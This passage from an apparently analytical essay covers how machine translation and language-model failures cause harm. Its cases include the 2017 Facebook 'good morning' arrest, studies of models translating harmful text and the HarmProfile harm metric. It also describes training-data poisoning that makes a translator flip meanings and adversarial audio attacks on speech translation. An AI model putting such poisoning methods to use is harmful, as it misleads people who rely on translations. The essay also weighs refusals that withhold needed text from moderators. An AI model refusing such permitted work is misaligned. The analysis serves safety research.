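- a health or safety risk that it adds, removes or mistranslates;
- a wrong or missing name;
- a reversed negation, or a statement that becomes much stronger or weaker;
- a wrong number, date, time or unit.

*How Small Can You Go?* (2025) describes SynCED-EnDe, a newer English–German collection with human-checked labels. It has equal numbers of sentences with and without errors, which helps in comparing detectors but doesn't reflect ordinary use. Suppose a detector catches 90% of critical errors and raises a false alarm on 5% of good translations. On a balanced test, 95% of its warnings are correct. If only one translation in 1,000 has a critical error, fewer than 2% are correct, so users would soon ignore them.

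Testing single sentences also works poorly for attacks that make a translator skip the rest of a text. If the translation of the swimming pool notice omits the lifeguard warning, the remaining sentence may still be translated perfectly, so the error only shows when someone compares the whole notice with the whole translation. Studies of the few attacks of this kind report how often text disappears. It would be more useful to know how often the missing part mattered, and whether readers who relied on the translation then did something dangerous.

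### Reversed meaning and the "good morning" arrest

The best-known example of a translation reversing a text's meaning is Facebook's mistranslation of an Arabic "good morning", which led Israeli police to arrest a Palestinian construction worker in October 2017. Li and colleagues give the English mistranslation as "attack it", but according to Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’*, it was "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew.

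The main facts are well supported. *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* (Magid, 2017) reports that a police spokeswoman confirmed to the Times of Israel that officers had arrested the man "on suspicion of incitement" and released him soon after. A Facebook engineering manager told Gizmodo that the company's system had made an error, and apologised to the man and his family. Other details come from the newspaper Haaretz alone, including the important one that no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. Police would neither confirm nor deny its account, according to Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian*.

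The cause of the error is less clear. Magid notes that the colloquial greeting differs by only one letter from the phrase for "hurt them". Readers of the linguistics blog Language Log discussed other possibilities under *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), including a rare dictionary sense of the Arabic verb, "to attack in the morning". Training on misspelt text might help if the system confused two letters, but if it chose the rare sense, it would need more examples of everyday Arabic.

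The photograph in the post showed the man beside a bulldozer, a vehicle that attackers had used before, and police took it as support for the false translation. Facebook was translating about 4.5 billion posts a day, according to Quartz's *Israel arrested a Palestinian after Facebook translated “Good morning” as “Attack them”*. If one translation in 100 million turned a greeting into a threat, that would be 45 a day. Most would never reach a police officer, or would reach one who asked an Arabic speaker. The harm therefore depends less on the translator's error rate than on how often officials act on a translation without checking it. None of the studies discussed here measured how often this happens.

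Legal translation can also go wrong in less dramatic ways. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined machine-translated exam questions used to test language models in other languages. The Romanian translation of a law question turned the estates of two dead people into their wealth. Wealth, unlike an estate, cannot sue a company, so the question no longer made legal sense. A Danish translation changed a plot of 200 acres to 200 hectares, about two and a half times the area. The same errors in a contract or a court file could cause someone to lose a case.

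Attackers can also cause such reversals. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020), altered training data made a German-to-English translator turn "iced coffee" into "hot coffee". With more than 30 altered examples, the attack always succeeded. The method does not depend on the topic, so a similar attack could make a patient ill by causing a translator to confuse "before meals" with "after meals". *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* considers attacks on video platforms and international conferences, including one in which the attacker plays adversarial audio aloud in the room.

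An experiment could fill part of the gap without putting anyone at risk. Researchers could give nurses, police officers or lawyers machine translations, some of which reverse the original's meaning, and count how many ask for a second opinion before deciding what to do.

### Harmful text in harmless tasks

A person can give a language model a harmful document and ask only for a translation or a summary. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested how nine models respond to such requests. They collected 1,357 harmful texts in ten categories and paired each with nine ordinary tasks, which gave 12,213 responses per model. They used OpenAI's moderation service to label each response as harmful or harmless.

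| Task | Harmful responses, average of nine models |
|---|---|
| Translate | 51.2% |
| Summarise | 40.0% |
| Explain | 35.2% |
| Polish the wording | 31.9% |
| Write posts on the same topic | 7.1% |

The models were more likely to repeat harmful material from the user than to add their own. Qwen3 produced harmful translations of 95.6% of the texts and Gemini 3 Pro of 61.4%, while Llama 3 gave harmful responses to 4.3% of requests across all nine tasks. GPT-5.2 gave harmful responses more often on average (35.5%) than the older GPT-4 Turbo (21.7%). Hateful texts led to harmful responses in about 10% of cases, compared with 53% for graphic violence. Asking a model to check the text first greatly reduced harmful output. The separate filters the study tested gave uneven protection.

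Chu and colleagues had people label 600 responses, and the moderation service agreed with those labels about 81% of the time. An uncensored language model wrote the harmful texts, which might have made them unrealistic, but 184 real posts from the forum 4chan gave nearly the same results as machine-written versions of them. The researchers do not claim that their rates show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

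A harmful response may not always be the wrong one. Chu and colleagues argue that a model should refuse to translate harmful text, as a conscientious human translator would, and cite a professional code that requires translators to turn down material that could harm the public. *No Language Left Behind* takes nearly the opposite view, that a translator should be able to translate any text faithfully, including toxic language. In the 2021 error test, removing toxicity even counts as a critical error. A model that softened a threat would therefore do better if judged on avoiding harm and worse if judged on faithfulness.

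Both positions are partly right, because the harm depends on who wants the translation. Someone who translates extremist propaganda for new readers can spread it further. But a moderator, a journalist or the person a post threatens needs to know what the text says, and a refusal can harm them by withholding it. Chu and colleagues report no excessive refusals, reasoning that all their texts were severe violations, but moderators have good reason to translate severe violations too. A better measurement would put the same text in requests from different people, and count both the translations that helped spread it and the refusals that kept a reader from understanding it.

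### What it takes to measure harmful output

A success rate treats a clumsy insult and a detailed plan for harassment as equal. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HarmProfile*, instead measured how severe and how varied a model's harmful output is. They collected 80,539 harmful texts from 23 language models, sorted into 15 categories and 57 subcategories. For each model and category, the harmfulness score is

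H = 0.5 × S + 0.5 × W.

Here S is a grade between 0 and 1 from StrongREJECT, an automatic scorer. GPT-4o mini compares ten of the model's texts with texts from three other models, and W is the share of comparisons in which it picks the model's text as the more harmful one. A second score, for diversity, averages three measures: how little the wording repeats, how far the texts differ in meaning, and what share of all topics they cover.

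The models' overall harmfulness scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.70, but the differences between categories were larger. GLM-5.1 scored 0.91 on financial scams and 0.47 on text that dehumanises people, so an operator worried about hate speech would learn little from its average.

Ma and colleagues conclude that both harmfulness and diversity grow with a model's general ability. The evidence is better for diversity, with a correlation of 0.55, than for harmfulness, where the correlation of 0.35 could be due to chance (p = 0.149).

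The harmfulness score needs some caution because it averages two measures, S and W, that often disagree about which models are worse (their correlation was only 0.41). Ma and colleagues say that combining them ensures that a model must rank highly on both, but an average does not ensure this. A model with S = 0.9 and W = 0.5 gets the same 0.7 as one with the values reversed. W is also relative. If every model became equally less harmful, each would still win about as often, so half the score would not reflect the improvement.

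The collection also omits some of what a model can produce. One model wrote over 5,000 hateful texts, and new topics became rare after about the first 3,000. The researchers then gave it 100 topics it had not covered, and it wrote about all of them.

HarmProfile shows that measuring more than refusal takes a lot of work, even when the harm is visible in the output. Measuring the neglected translation errors would take more, because they can be seen only by comparing the translation with the original. "The pool is open" would score close to zero for harmfulness, even though the translation has left out a warning. A translation benchmark would have to score both texts together and specify who relies on the translation and for what. People would also have to judge the consequences, since neither half of Ma and colleagues' score measures what happens to a reader.

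### Do attackers have easier means?

Gilmer and colleagues' point that attackers may prefer a cruder method could justify neglecting some of these behaviours. An attacker who wants abusive text can write it, and does not need a gibberish prompt to make a chatbot produce it. Chu and colleagues obtained 2,500 candidate texts for their study just by asking a small uncensored model for them. Someone whose chatbot refuses to translate propaganda can use another translator. The harm that matters is what an attack adds to what the attacker could do anyway. If a campaign could publish 300 hateful posts by ordinary means and 320 with an elaborate attack, the attack adds only 20.

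This argument is convincing for gibberish and fairly convincing for harmful documents. It is weaker when the victim relies on a system that the attacker has altered. Someone who wants to frame a neighbour could fake a screenshot of a threatening translation much more easily than tamper with a translator, but an officer who opened the real post and pressed "translate" would find no threat. If the translator had been altered, the officer would see the threat on the platform itself, and one alteration could affect everybody who uses the phrase. The argument does not apply to accidents, which need no attacker.

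It is also unclear whether researchers neglected these behaviours after weighing the alternatives. In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology and found that 41 did not discuss ethics. The papers differed on which harms their work might cause, and those on adversarial attacks mentioned misuse least often. English appeared in 97% of the papers, and only one, on Tibetan, dealt with a truly low-resource language. Such languages tend to have the most added toxicity in translation, and developers working with them are less likely to notice altered training data.
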